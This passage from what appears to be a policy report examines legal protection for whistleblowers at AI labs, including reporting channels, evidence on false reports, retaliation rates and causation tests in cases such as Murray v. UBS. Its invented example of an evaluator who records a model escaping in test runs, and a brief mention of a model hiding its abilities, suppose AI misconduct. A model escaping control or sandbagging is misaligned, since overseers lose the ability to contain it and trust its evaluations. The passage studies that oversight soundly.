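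Under British law, if an employer authorises a procedure for reporting to an outsider, a report made through it counts as a report to the employer, so the lowest tier applies. Japan has a similar rule for outsiders whom the company designates in advance. A lab could name an evaluation company or a safety institute in its policy, and its staff could then consult people who understand the evidence without meeting a higher standard of evidence themselves. The drawback is that the company chooses the outsider and can later reverse that choice.

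The testers may need protection as well. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower provisions before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An outside evaluator who finds the fault herself and reports it to the attorney general against the lab's wishes therefore has no claim under that Act if the lab ends her contract. The EU directive covers people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Ganz and Koch recommend covering evaluation organisations as well as their employees, since a lab can punish a critical evaluator by ending its contract with her whole company.

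### What the labs promise

A lab can promise its staff more than the law requires, for example by protecting every good-faith report. Outsiders can't always check whether a lab does this, because not every lab publishes its policy, and AIWI was still campaigning for publication in July 2026. One such promise appeared in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, which the company has since revised. Staff could report "potential" breaches of the policy anonymously to a senior officer. Anthropic promised a procedure that would protect them from retaliation and let them go to the board if the report concerned that officer. The policy set no belief standard for these reports.

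Labs' published safety frameworks tend to be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many of the frameworks use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, but a report about executives needs a recipient who doesn't answer to them. The scores measure only what companies have written down, so a lab with a good reporting channel would still score badly if its framework lacked detail.

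The legal force of a promise also depends on where it appears. If a large developer commits in its SB 53 framework not to punish good-faith safety reports, breaking that commitment violates state law. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so a fired employee would not get her job back this way, but the penalty would give the company a reason to keep its word. Breaking the same promise in a staff handbook would not carry that penalty.

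### The EU AI Office's channel

In November 2025 the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI models, opened a reporting channel for people who work with AI companies. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the channel's users. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports in any EU language, with supporting documents. Through a secure inbox, the office can ask whistleblowers follow-up questions without learning who they are. The office's other two routes, for ordinary complaints, require names, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

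According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three dedicated staff members receive all reports, and the AI Office needs the whistleblower's consent to share anything that identifies her. The office promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and to give results within three months, or six at most. AIWI helped draft the channel's policies and is enthusiastic about it, but says it can't verify how well the protections work in practice.

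For its first eight months, the channel offered confidentiality but no specific protection against retaliation for reports about the AI Act. That changed on 2 August 2026, when the whistleblower directive began to cover breaches of the Act explicitly. On the same day, the office gained formal powers to investigate providers of general-purpose models and enforce the rules against them, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The directive would now cover, for example, an employee's report that one of the most advanced models has inadequate cybersecurity, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

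The office invites reports on a wider range of conduct than the directive covers. At the launch it also welcomed information about activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", whether or not they broke the Act. The directive covers breaches of EU law, including conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, so someone who reports a danger outside that scope may not be protected if her employer fires her.

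Staff in California can use the AI Office's channel too, but AIWI notes that the directive protects only people whose contracts fall under EU law. Neither SB 53 nor the AWPA lists the AI Office as a recipient. AIWI suggests that some American employees could get protection from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme if their information shows that the company misled shareholders, though this requires a separate procedure and legal advice. Without that protection, an evaluator in San Francisco who sends her test logs to the AI Office relies mainly on it to keep her name secret.

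## How common frivolous, mistaken and false claims are

Companies and officials who favour strict thresholds often argue that looser ones would bring a flood of frivolous claims. In that argument, "frivolous" can mean any of four things:

- A **knowingly false report** is a lie. The evaluator in the invented case would be making one if she had edited the log to show four escapes that never happened.
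- A **mistaken report** is honest but wrong. She reports that the fix has failed, when in fact it has worked.
- An **unsubstantiated report** is one that an investigation did not confirm. The fix may well have failed, but the investigators ran too few tests to find out.
- A **frivolous claim** has no arguable basis in fact or law, such as a report that a model must be dangerous because it answers so quickly.

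Only a knowingly false report requires dishonesty. A frivolous claim can be perfectly sincere, and a skilful lie can look well founded.

A reasonable-belief standard deliberately protects honest mistakes, so the share of reports that turn out to be wrong is a poor argument for a stricter standard. Anyone arguing for a stricter standard needs to show that the reasonable-belief standard protects many lies or baseless claims, and most published statistics don't measure either.

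In Germany, a person who knowingly makes a false report that harms a company's reputation may face criminal sanctions and have to pay damages, according to Bigus and Momsen's *Whistleblowing*, a survey of law and research.

### A hundred honest reports

Suppose 100 evaluators at different companies are each in the same position as the evaluator after 50 clean retests. Each correctly estimates a 13.5% chance that the fix has failed. All of them report their doubts to a regulator, which runs another 50 tests on every model.

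About 86 of the fixes have worked, so testing them finds nothing. About 14 have failed. A model that escapes in 2% of runs has a 64% chance of escaping at least once in 50 runs, so the regulator confirms about nine of the failures and misses the other five.

Every evaluator was honest and had good grounds for reporting, and the reports exposed nine dangerous models. But the regulator would then publish a substantiation rate of 9%, and a newspaper might write that 91% of whistleblowers' reports were unfounded. If the regulator had run 150 tests on each model instead of 50, it would have confirmed about 13 reports, and the rate would have risen by about half even though the evaluators were no more honest and their judgment was no better.

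A high confirmation rate isn't necessarily a good sign either. If only evaluators who had seen the model escape again after the fix dared to report, the regulator would confirm nearly every report but never hear about most of the faulty models.

### Federal employees' disclosures

The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (OSC) receives disclosures of wrongdoing from federal employees. Its staff have 45 days to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the wrongdoing occurred. If they think so, the office refers the disclosure to the head of the agency concerned, who has to investigate and report back. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* gives these figures:

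| Fiscal year | New disclosures | Referred to agency heads | Substantiated at least in part | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 928 | 27 | 45 | 29 |
| 2023 | 1,237 | 19 | 44 | 26 |
| 2024 | 1,757 | 28 | 34 | 8 |
| 2025 | 2,535 | 23 | 30 | 17 |

OSC referred only 0.9% of the disclosures it received in 2025, while agencies confirmed wrongdoing in 64% of the investigations with a listed result that year (30 of 47). People who distrust whistleblowers can cite the first figure, and people who trust them can cite the second. Both figures are correct, but they have different denominators. They also mostly concern different cases, because an investigation that ends in one year often began in an earlier one, which is how agencies could substantiate 30 disclosures in a year when OSC referred only 23.

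The other 99.1% were not necessarily baseless. "Substantial likelihood" is a stricter test than reasonable belief, so an employee can have good grounds for a disclosure and still fail to persuade OSC. The office also closes cases that are duplicates, late or outside its jurisdiction, whether or not the allegations are true. With the whistleblower's consent, it can also refer a matter to the agency without finding a substantial likelihood, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. The published table gives no separate total for those referrals.

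Policy and staffing probably affect the referral rate as much as the quality of disclosures does. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of disclosures nearly tripled, while referrals stayed between 19 and 28 a year. It seems unlikely that almost none of the extra disclosures had merit. *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*, by POGO, a watchdog group that criticises OSC, reports that the office cut its target for referrals from 60 to 20. (POGO also puts the 2025 referrals at 27, using a law firm's analysis, while OSC's table has 23.) The new disclosures may also have been weaker on average, since the mass dismissals of 2025 gave many federal employees reason to be angry. We can't tell from these figures how much each explanation contributed.

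The 64% figure covers only the few disclosures that passed OSC's screening, so it is weak evidence about the rest. Each agency also investigates the accusations against itself, so it has a reason to find no wrongdoing, although OSC reviews whether the findings seem reasonable.

### Tips to the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their original information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. If rewards attract bad reports, the SEC's program is a good place to look for them.

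The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips, of which two people sent about 12,000, or 44%. *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*, a commentary by the law firm Carlton Fields, reports that the same two people sent more than 14,000 the year before and about 7,000 in 2023. Any estimate of the share of SEC tips that are useful depends heavily on whether it includes theirs.

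During the year the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and refused awards to 275. The 15% approval rate doesn't measure how many tips were accurate, because people apply for an award after the SEC has won a case, and it turns many of them down for reasons unrelated to accuracy. An applicant's information may have arrived only after the SEC had asked her about the subject, or it may have been correct but never reached the investigators. A true tip that leads to a $900,000 penalty normally earns no award, because the penalty is too small.

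The SEC also barred five people from the programme for frivolous claims in 2025, up from one in 2024. It can bar anyone who makes three or more award claims that it finds frivolous or without a plausible connection to the case. These claims were requests for money rather than tips, and often sought a share of the proceeds from a case to which the person's tip had contributed nothing. The SEC's report gives no number for tips that were knowingly false. The bars show that an agency can shut out persistent abusers without raising the requirements for everyone else.

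### Lawsuits under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep part of the money recovered. Lawyers call these *qui tam* suits. The Justice Department investigates each one and decides whether to join it. If the department declines, the whistleblower can continue the suit alone.

Whistleblowers filed 1,297 of these suits in fiscal year 2025, a record, up from 980 the year before, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) cites the department as counting more than 780 further suits by April 2026, which would put this year on course for another record. The settlements and judgments in whistleblowers' suits divide like this:

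| Period | Government joined or otherwise pursued | Government declined |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024 | $2.32 billion | $0.31 billion |
| Fiscal year 2025 | $3.05 billion | $2.29 billion |
| October 1986 to September 2025 | $53.1 billion | $7.9 billion |

The government's refusal to join a whistleblower's suit doesn't prove that the suit was frivolous. The Justice Department may decline because the sum is small or its lawyers are busy. Some declined suits surely are frivolous, but plenty were not: settlements and judgments in declined suits have totaled $7.9 billion since 1986, 13% of the total from all whistleblowers' suits.

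The department's statistics give the money recovered in each group but not the number of suits, so they can't be used to calculate how often either kind succeeds. A few huge cases can also dominate a year's total. In 2025 the declined suits' share jumped to 43%. Jones Day's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) notes that about $2.8 billion of that year's health care total came from three verdicts, all on appeal. Whistleblowers receive their share from money the government has collected. In declined suits, those payments equalled 29% of the year's settlements and judgments in 2022 but only 2% in 2025, so defendants have probably not yet paid most of the 2025 total, and an appeal court may decide that they don't have to.

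The Justice Department can also have a whistleblower's suit dismissed, but it rarely does, according to Li's *Government Control over Qui Tam Suits and Separation of Powers*. This might mean that few suits are hopeless, or equally that the department is content to let defendants pay to fight them.

### Company hotlines

Official agencies see only the reports that employees take outside the company. Most figures on internal reports come from firms that sell products or services to the companies involved. NAVEX, which sells hotline software, publishes a yearly benchmark based on its customers' records. In the early 2020s, the median customer substantiated a little over 40% of the reports it closed, and customers substantiated named reports more often than anonymous ones. Each company decides what "substantiated" means, and most of these reports concern ordinary workplace matters such as harassment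 or expenses. Investigators substantiate fewer reports when they can't ask follow-up questions, so the lower rate for anonymous reports doesn't show that anonymous employees are less honest.

In a KPMG survey of 700 German companies, 4% said they had received knowingly false reports or reports motivated by revenge, and 90% said they had received no malicious reports. Whistleblower Network News' *Major Study Busts the Myth of the ‘Vengeful Whistleblower’* (2021), an article on an advocacy site, treats this as proof that such reports are very rare.

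The survey is some evidence that malicious reports are rare, but the 4% is the share of companies that received any, not the share of reports that were malicious. Four per cent of the 700 companies is 28. If each of those received one false report, the 28 false reports would be 0.04% of a total of 70,000 reports, but 10% of a total of 280. The survey also misses any lie that a company failed to detect. Nearly a quarter of German companies had set up no reporting system because they feared a "culture of denunciation", so some of those with no malicious reports may have had no channel to receive them.

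### Reporting to keep a job

A more specific worry is that an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work might file a report to make the dismissal look like retaliation. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018), a laboratory experiment on the effects of legal protection, brings together the main sources for this idea.

Most assertions that employees file such claims lead back to one 1996 book on New York City's administration, by Anechiarico and Jacobs. They write that some "disgruntled, incompetent, or otherwise poorly performing employees" will file claims to keep their jobs or harass their supervisors, and they describe cases. Mechtenberg and colleagues point out that four later works by other scholars repeat the same arguments and cases, so a reader who finds all five in a footnote could easily mistake them for separate findings.

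The other source is a 2004 *USA Today* article about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which quotes a practitioner complaining about whistleblowers who raise issues "to gain personal protection for marginal performance". The practitioner also says that "we find some merit" in those issues. So these employees may have had selfish motives, but they weren't making things up, and a regulator would still want to know what they knew.

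All of this evidence is anecdotal. It shows that some employees have probably misused whistleblower law to protect themselves, but not what share of whistleblowers they make up. Mechtenberg and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed 56% of the 27,921 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016. But those were retaliation complaints, which can fail even when the original report was true.

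An underperforming worker could still gain from a weak report without winning a case. The AWPA would put most of the burden of proof on the employer, so a manager with few records of her performance might keep her for another year, or pay her to leave, to avoid a fight. Bigus and Momsen also find a prediction in economic theory that protecting whistleblowers may bring more meritless claims. The theory gives only the direction of the effect, so estimating its size requires data.

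The tactic has limits. A company that recorded her poor work before she reported anything has a good defence. She must also meet the belief standard, which is a real obstacle in many jobs but less of one for an evaluator with access to thousands of test logs.

### Who reports, and why

Research suggests that the typical whistleblower is not a failing employee. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite several studies in which people who reported fraud often felt morally obliged to do so. In 2005 Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran pooled earlier studies and found that whistleblowers tended to perform somewhat better at work than colleagues who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet.

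These studies are systematic, so they deserve more weight than the New York cases. But much of the research relies on people's accounts of themselves, and few people would tell a researcher that they reported their employer to avoid being sacked. Even if whistleblowers are better workers than their colleagues on average, one in twenty could still have reported for that reason.

A good test would compare employees' performance ratings from before they reported with the results of the investigations. If employees with poor ratings reported more often than others, and investigators confirmed their reports less often, that would support the worry. Neither the surveys of motives nor the stories from New York include this information.

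In a review of the usual objections to whistleblower rewards, economists Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo found little evidence that rewards produce many false reports, even though a person who might receive millions of dollars has a reason to exaggerate. They also found little evidence for the other objections. Nyreröd told Whistleblower Network News that people have few incentives to send malicious reports through reporting channels in general, and that good design can discourage such reports further.

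That is a fair reading of what is known, but the SEC and OSC don't publish counts of knowingly false tips or disclosures, so a moderate number of lies could go unnoticed in either system. A very large number would probably be noticed. The SEC noticed the two people who sent 12,000 tips, and its staff would have good reason to complain to Congress if thousands of others were inventing frauds for money.

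### How far the figures apply to AI labs

No public figures exist on how many reports from AI lab staff are false, mistaken or baseless. The rates from other fields are a weak guide, but the number of reports made in those fields is more useful.

The federal government employs roughly two million civilians, so 2,535 disclosures a year is a little over one for every thousand employees. If frontier labs had 10,000 staff in total who reported at the same rate, the authorities would receive about a dozen reports a year. At ten times that rate, they would receive about 130. OSC's disclosure unit expects to have ten full-time staff in 2026, at a cost of about $2.8 million, or about $1,100 per disclosure at the 2025 volume. An AI report would cost far more to check, because someone has to get access to the model and rerun the tests. But even at $100,000 each, 130 reports would cost $13 million a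 year, which is small compared with the potential harm from one missed catastrophe. Finding people able to do the checking would be harder than paying for it.

The two people who sent the SEC so many reports suggest that a few people could also send many reports to any channel open to the public, such as the one the FRONTIER Act would create. This is less of a risk under a law like SB 53 or the AWPA, which protects only people who work for an AI company. Neither law pays for information, so people also have less reason to send in a speculative report in the hope of a reward.

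It is harder to say whether lab employees would be more tempted than federal employees to report in order to keep their jobs. Many own shares that vest in stages, and staying for six more months might be worth more than a federal employee earns in several years, which makes the tactic more attractive. On the other hand, a good AI researcher can usually find another job quickly, and may not want a reputation in a small field for reporting an employer on weak grounds. Poor performance is hard to document in research, where a year without results can be bad luck, so a lab that wants to protect itself should write careful, timely performance reviews.

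AI lab employees' expertise should reduce the number of frivolous claims, because someone who builds AI models knows, for example, that a fast answer isn't a sign of danger. The remaining bad reports will be harder to spot. A specialist could need weeks to check a plausible but mistaken claim that a model is hiding its abilities, compared with the five minutes a regulator needs to reject an absurd one.

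The biggest difference is that reports from AI labs will often be forecasts. In one disclosure that an agency substantiated in 2025, employees of the Mine Safety and Health Administration reported that it had avoided inspecting working mines in the Pacific territories by listing them as "abandoned". An investigator can check whether a mine is operating, but can't confirm in the same way that a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of helping to kill 100,000 people. If a thousand employees each reported a separate danger of that size, and all of them had the odds exactly right, about 999 of the disasters would not happen. A warning that led the company to fix the fault would also look wrong, because no disaster would follow.

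Investigators can still check the facts behind a forecast. They can establish whether the model escaped four times in 200 runs, whether the manager said that engineers had fixed the fault, and how many retests the company ran before release. An agency that receives AI disclosures should record separately whether the facts were accurate and whether the danger materialised. Otherwise, it will count careful warnings as false alarms. The agency could in principle also test the forecasts, by checking whether about one in seven of the faults that employees rated at 13.5% turned out to be real. That would take dozens of comparable reports, probably more than lab employees will file in several years.

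The first official figures should come from California, where SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' disclosures every year from 2027. The numbers may be tiny at first, and if there are only five disclosures in a year, confirming one more of them would raise the substantiation rate by 20 percentage points.

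## How often retaliation happens and how it is proved

Estimates of the share of whistleblowers punished by their employers range from about a fifth to more than four-fifths. Much of the variation comes from differences in whom researchers count as a whistleblower and what they count as punishment.

### What employees report in surveys

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association for corporate ethics staff, regularly surveys employees about misconduct at work. In 2013, about one in five of the American employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. The figure was 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. Retaliation is unlikely to have become nearly four times as common in seven years, and changes in the survey or in who answered it may explain part of the rise. The 2020 figure also comes from the first year of the pandemic, when employers were cutting jobs and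 hours for many reasons. A worker who had reported misconduct and then lost work might reasonably have blamed the report.

The association defines retaliation broadly, and its list has included being ignored by colleagues as well as losing pay or a job. Being ignored would rarely support a lawsuit, so we can't tell from the survey how many employees had a legal claim.

The Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed about 42,000 federal employees in 2010. Roughly a third of those who thought their agency had identified them as the source of a report said they then experienced reprisals or threats. The proportion was about the same in the Board's 1992 survey, although Congress strengthened the law in between. The figure leaves out people whose agency never learned who had reported, so the rate among everyone who reported was probably lower.

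Both surveys measure what employees believe about their employers' motives. An employee may wrongly blame her report for a missed promotion, or may never learn that her report was the reason. Surveys of current staff also miss many of the people who suffered most, because those people have been dismissed.

### What happens in famous cases

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses news reports, interviews and academic sources. Beri and Baker drew the 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by Wikipedia and the other by the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

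Of these 30 whistleblowers, 17 (57%) definitely suffered retaliation. The evidence on three more was unclear, and counting them would raise the figure to 67%. Neither figure allows for chance. With so few cases, a different random draw from the same lists could easily have given a figure as low as 40% or as high as 80%.

| Outcome | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
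| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Career harmed | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Career helped | 17–30% |

A 2010 paper by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found an even higher rate in well-known fraud cases at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their duties.

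Famous cases probably overstate the risk of retaliation for a typical employee, because someone who is fired for reporting a problem has more reason to go to a journalist than someone whose manager fixes it. Beri and Baker found that half of the whistleblowers they studied first reported to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% eventually did so. They acknowledge that their sample includes only people whose reports eventually succeeded.

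A small difference in publicity can produce a large difference in measured retaliation rates. Suppose 1,000 employees report misconduct and their employers punish 200 of them. If one in 20 of the punished employees becomes well known, and one in 100 of the others does, the public will hear of 10 who suffered retaliation and 8 who didn't. A researcher who studied those 18 would find a retaliation rate of 56%, though the true rate was 20%.

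Nobody has published a retaliation rate for AI labs. A rate of 20% to 33% might be a sensible guess for staff who raise ordinary problems with a manager. Someone who tells a regulator that a model is unfit for release is more like the whistleblowers in the famous cases, because she threatens something the company values highly. Beri and Baker expect the money at stake in AI to give companies an extra incentive to retaliate.

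Retaliation can also do more harm at a lab. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put engineers' median pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in company shares or similar awards. If a court calculated lost pay from salary alone, doubling that amount would do little more than replace what the employee had lost. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably count the shares, but they want legislation to make that certain. A foreign employee who loses her job may also lose her visa, which makes it hard to stay in the country and fight the case.

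### The two steps of a retaliation claim

Suppose the evaluator from the invented case loses her job six weeks after telling her manager about the four escapes. The company says she was often late with her reports. She has to convince a court that the disclosure contributed to her dismissal.

Under the AWPA, SB 53, California's section 1102.5 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a dismissed whistleblower must first show by a *preponderance of the evidence* (that is, more likely than not) that her disclosure contributed to the dismissal, even in a minor way. She will normally need evidence that someone involved in the decision knew about the disclosure. It will help her case if the dismissal came soon after the disclosure. A good performance review from the month before would also help, as would a message in which her manager complains that she is holding up a release.

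If she succeeds, the company has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, not just that it could have. For example, a company may have a rule that allows it to dismiss people for late reports but enforce it only against people who have annoyed management.

In federal employees' cases, courts examine three things at this second step, following the Federal Circuit's *Carr v. Social Security Administration* (1999):

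- how strong the employer's evidence for the dismissal is;
- how strong a motive to retaliate the people involved in the decision had;
- how the employer treats similar employees who have not blown the whistle.

Comparison with other employees is often the most informative evidence. A company that says it fired a whistleblower for lateness will have trouble defending that reason if five other evaluators were equally late and kept their jobs, but it has a good defence if it dismissed three of the five in the same month.

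The standard of proof can decide a close case. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed the evaluator even if she had disclosed nothing. That would be enough to prove the company's defence under the ordinary civil standard, but not under the clear and convincing standard, which requires much more certainty.

This rule will sometimes protect someone whose employer would have dismissed her anyway. Legislatures accept those mistakes because the employer knows its own reasons, keeps the performance records, and can write down its concerns before any dispute begins. The employee usually sees little of this evidence until a court orders the employer to hand it over.

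### Main causes and bad motives

Other laws require stronger proof. Some require the employee to prove *but-for* causation, meaning that she would have kept her job if she had not made the disclosure. The U.S. Department of Labor applies this test under section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which protects workers who report unsafe workplaces. In Britain, the disclosure must be the only or principal reason for the dismissal. Some American courts used to require proof that the employer had a retaliatory motive.

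Two versions of the evaluator's dismissal show how much the choice of test matters. In both, her manager cared more about her late reports than about the disclosure. In the first, he would have given her another three months if she had kept quiet. In the second, he would have dismissed her on the same day even if she had said nothing.

| Test | She would have kept her job | She would have lost it anyway |
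|---|---|---|
| Contributing factor | She wins | She wins unless the company can prove this by clear and convincing evidence |
| But-for cause | She wins if she can prove this | She loses |
| Principal reason | She loses | She loses |
| Retaliatory motive | She wins only if the manager also meant to punish her | She probably loses |

Oddly, British law can make a punishment short of dismissal easier to challenge than a dismissal. For the lesser punishment, a worker needs to show only that the disclosure had a material influence on the employer, meaning more than a trivial one. A manager who cuts the evaluator's bonus partly because of her disclosure has therefore broken the law, but one who dismisses her for the same mixture of reasons may not have.

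An older American method requires the employee to show that the employer's stated lawful reason is a *pretext*, meaning a false reason that hides the real one. This can fail employees whose employers had both lawful and retaliatory motives, as Wallen Lawson's case shows. Lawson, who sold paint for PPG Architectural Finishes, complained to the company's ethics hotline that his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong colour so that PPG would not have to buy it back from the shop. PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. A federal judge rejected his whistleblower claim because he hadn't shown that this explanation was a pretext.

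In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that the trial judge had used the wrong test for section 1102.5. Lawson needed to show only that his complaints contributed to the decision, even if PPG's stated reason was also true. PPG then had to prove its defence.

New York's section 740 covers more dangers than California's laws do, but it bans retaliation "because" of a disclosure and doesn't mention contributing factors or clear and convincing evidence. An engineer in a lab's Manhattan office might therefore find it harder than a colleague in San Francisco to show that she lost her job because of her report.

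### *Murray v. UBS*

Trevor Murray wrote research on commercial mortgage bonds for the Swiss bank UBS. Federal rules required him to certify that his published reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to make his research more favourable to their business. The supervisor recommended removing him from the team or moving him to a trading job that did not require certification. UBS dismissed him in February 2012, saying that it was cutting staff after heavy losses.

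Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A jury awarded him nearly $1 million in 2017, but the Second Circuit set the verdict aside because the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent".

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). The Act requires an employee to show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, but not that the employer was hostile. An employer that removes a whistleblower because of the disclosure breaks the law even if it sincerely believes he would be happier elsewhere. In the Court's view, Congress chose the two-step rule as the test of intent and deliberately made it easier for employees to meet than the usual rule in discrimination cases.

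A rule that required whistleblowers to prove spite would miss some cases at AI labs, because a manager can have friendly or commercial reasons for moving someone who raises concerns. The manager might take an evaluator off release testing because she seems stressed, or because the product team finds her hard to work with. If she seems stressed because she thinks the model is dangerous, or the product team finds her difficult because she keeps mentioning it, then her disclosure contributed to the move.

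In February 2025, a Second Circuit panel voted 2–1 to throw out Murray's verdict again, this time over the definition of a contributing factor. The trial judge had told jurors that it meant a factor that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss Murray. The majority held that a disclosure could tend to affect such decisions without having affected this one, and ordered a new trial.

The distinction is real but small. The phrase is familiar in whistleblower law, and the Federal Circuit used almost the same words in a federal employee's case in 1993. A jury that had heard the evidence about UBS's actual reasons is unlikely to have found for Murray on the basis of a general tendency. But the ruling left him facing a second trial 13 years after he lost his job. Since the AWPA uses the same two-step rule, lawyers would argue over the same words in AI cases unless Congress defined them.

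### California's rules for lab staff

SB 53 copies the two-step rule applied in *Lawson*, and the developer's defence must rest on "legitimate, independent reasons". The employee can also ask a court for a temporary order during the case. Given Murray's experience, such an order may be worth more than the final remedy. Ganz and Koch recommend granting these orders when there is reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke the law, and keeping them in force during any appeal.

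A separate California law, SB 497, has helped employees with the first step since January 2024. If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected activities, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer rebuts it. Ganz and Koch want the same rule in AI whistleblower laws. The evaluator, dismissed after six weeks, could use it if her disclosure fell under section 1102.5. It is less certain that she could use it for a report of catastrophic risk, because SB 53 put that protection in a new chapter of the Labor Code, and the main provision containing the presumption refers to the older chapter.

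A simple calculation shows how much weight 90 days can bear. Suppose that a lab dismisses 4% of its staff each year for reasons unconnected with safety, and that 200 employees make disclosures. By coincidence alone, about two of them would lose their jobs within 90 days:

200 × 0.04 × (90 ÷ 365) ≈ 2

If the lab dismissed ten of the 200 in that period, the presumption would be right about eight of them. If it dismissed two, the presumption might be wrong about both. A judge looking at one dismissal won't know which type of lab this is, so it makes sense for timing to be enough to bring a claim but not enough to prove it.

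An employer can avoid the presumption of retaliation by waiting more than 90 days to act, whereas Japan's version lasts a year. The presumption never lapses for an evaluator who reports problems every week, because each report starts a new period.

### What happens to retaliation complaints

Employees have won fewer cases under the two-step rule than its wording suggests. Employees claiming retaliation under most federal statutes start with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the Labor Department that investigates these complaints. Mechtenberg and colleagues counted 27,921 cases between 2006 and 2016, of which the department dismissed 56%. Employees won, settled or withdrew the other 12,300 or so.

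OSHA's yearly tables into the early 2020s show a broadly similar pattern. The agency dismisses around half of the complaints it investigates and formally finds in the employee's favour in only a few per cent. Roughly a fifth to a quarter end in a settlement. These figures could be used to argue that nearly all complaints fail or that about one in four gets the employee something. Both claims are hard to check because the tables count all settlements the same way, whether the company paid a large sum to avoid losing or a small one to avoid legal fees.

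The tables combine complaints under more than 20 statutes with different rules. Over half the complaints usually come under section 11(c), which uses the but-for test and gives workers only 30 days to file. These complaints are a poor guide to how someone would do under the AWPA, which has an easier test. The dismissal total also doesn't show how many employees filed too late, worked for a company the statute doesn't cover, or lost their jobs for another reason.

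In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), law professor Richard Moberly studied the Labor Department's decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. OSHA found for the employee in 3.6% of the cases it decided, and administrative judges did so in 6.5% of the cases that reached them. Yet the Act had the same contributing-factor test that supporters of AI whistleblowers now want.

Moberly found that many claimants lost before anyone seriously examined why the company had dismissed them. Some had missed the deadline, which was then 90 days. Some worked for a private subsidiary of a public company, and others had reported misconduct that didn't fit the statute's list of frauds. Moberly also concluded that OSHA often seemed to demand more proof of causation than the Act required.

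These losses don't show whether the employers retaliated. A company can dismiss a whistleblower purely out of revenge and still win because she missed a 90-day filing deadline by one day. But some of the claimants who lost on a deadline would have lost on the facts too, and the claims that reach a judge may be weaker than average because the strongest ones often settle early.

Congress accepted part of this criticism. In 2010 it doubled the filing deadline to 180 days and made clear that the Act covers many subsidiaries. In *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions: Ten Years Later* (2012), Moberly still judged that the Act had failed to protect people who suffered retaliation. Ganz and Koch recommend giving AI whistleblowers at least three years to file.

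Lab staff face a similar risk of losing because the law doesn't cover them. Under SB 53, a contractor, a researcher without responsibility for serious safety risks, or an engineer who reports a danger threatening 40 people could lose even with an employer's written confession of retaliation, so easing the burden of proof would not help them.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led the product policy team, which writes rules for how people may use the company's products. The *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story in February, reported that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. She had told colleagues that it might harm some users, and that OpenAI's safeguards against child-exploitation material and teenagers' access to adult content were not good enough.

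OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The company said her departure was not related to any issue she had raised while working there.

A lawyer would first have to find a protected disclosure. Section 1102.5 would not cover what she told colleagues who had no authority over her or the problem. She would also need reasonable cause to believe that the product would break a law. Weak safeguards against child-exploitation material might support that belief, but a general view that erotic chatbots are bad for people would not. SB 53's danger clause would not protect her, because it covers only catastrophes that come about in certain listed ways, and none of these harms does.

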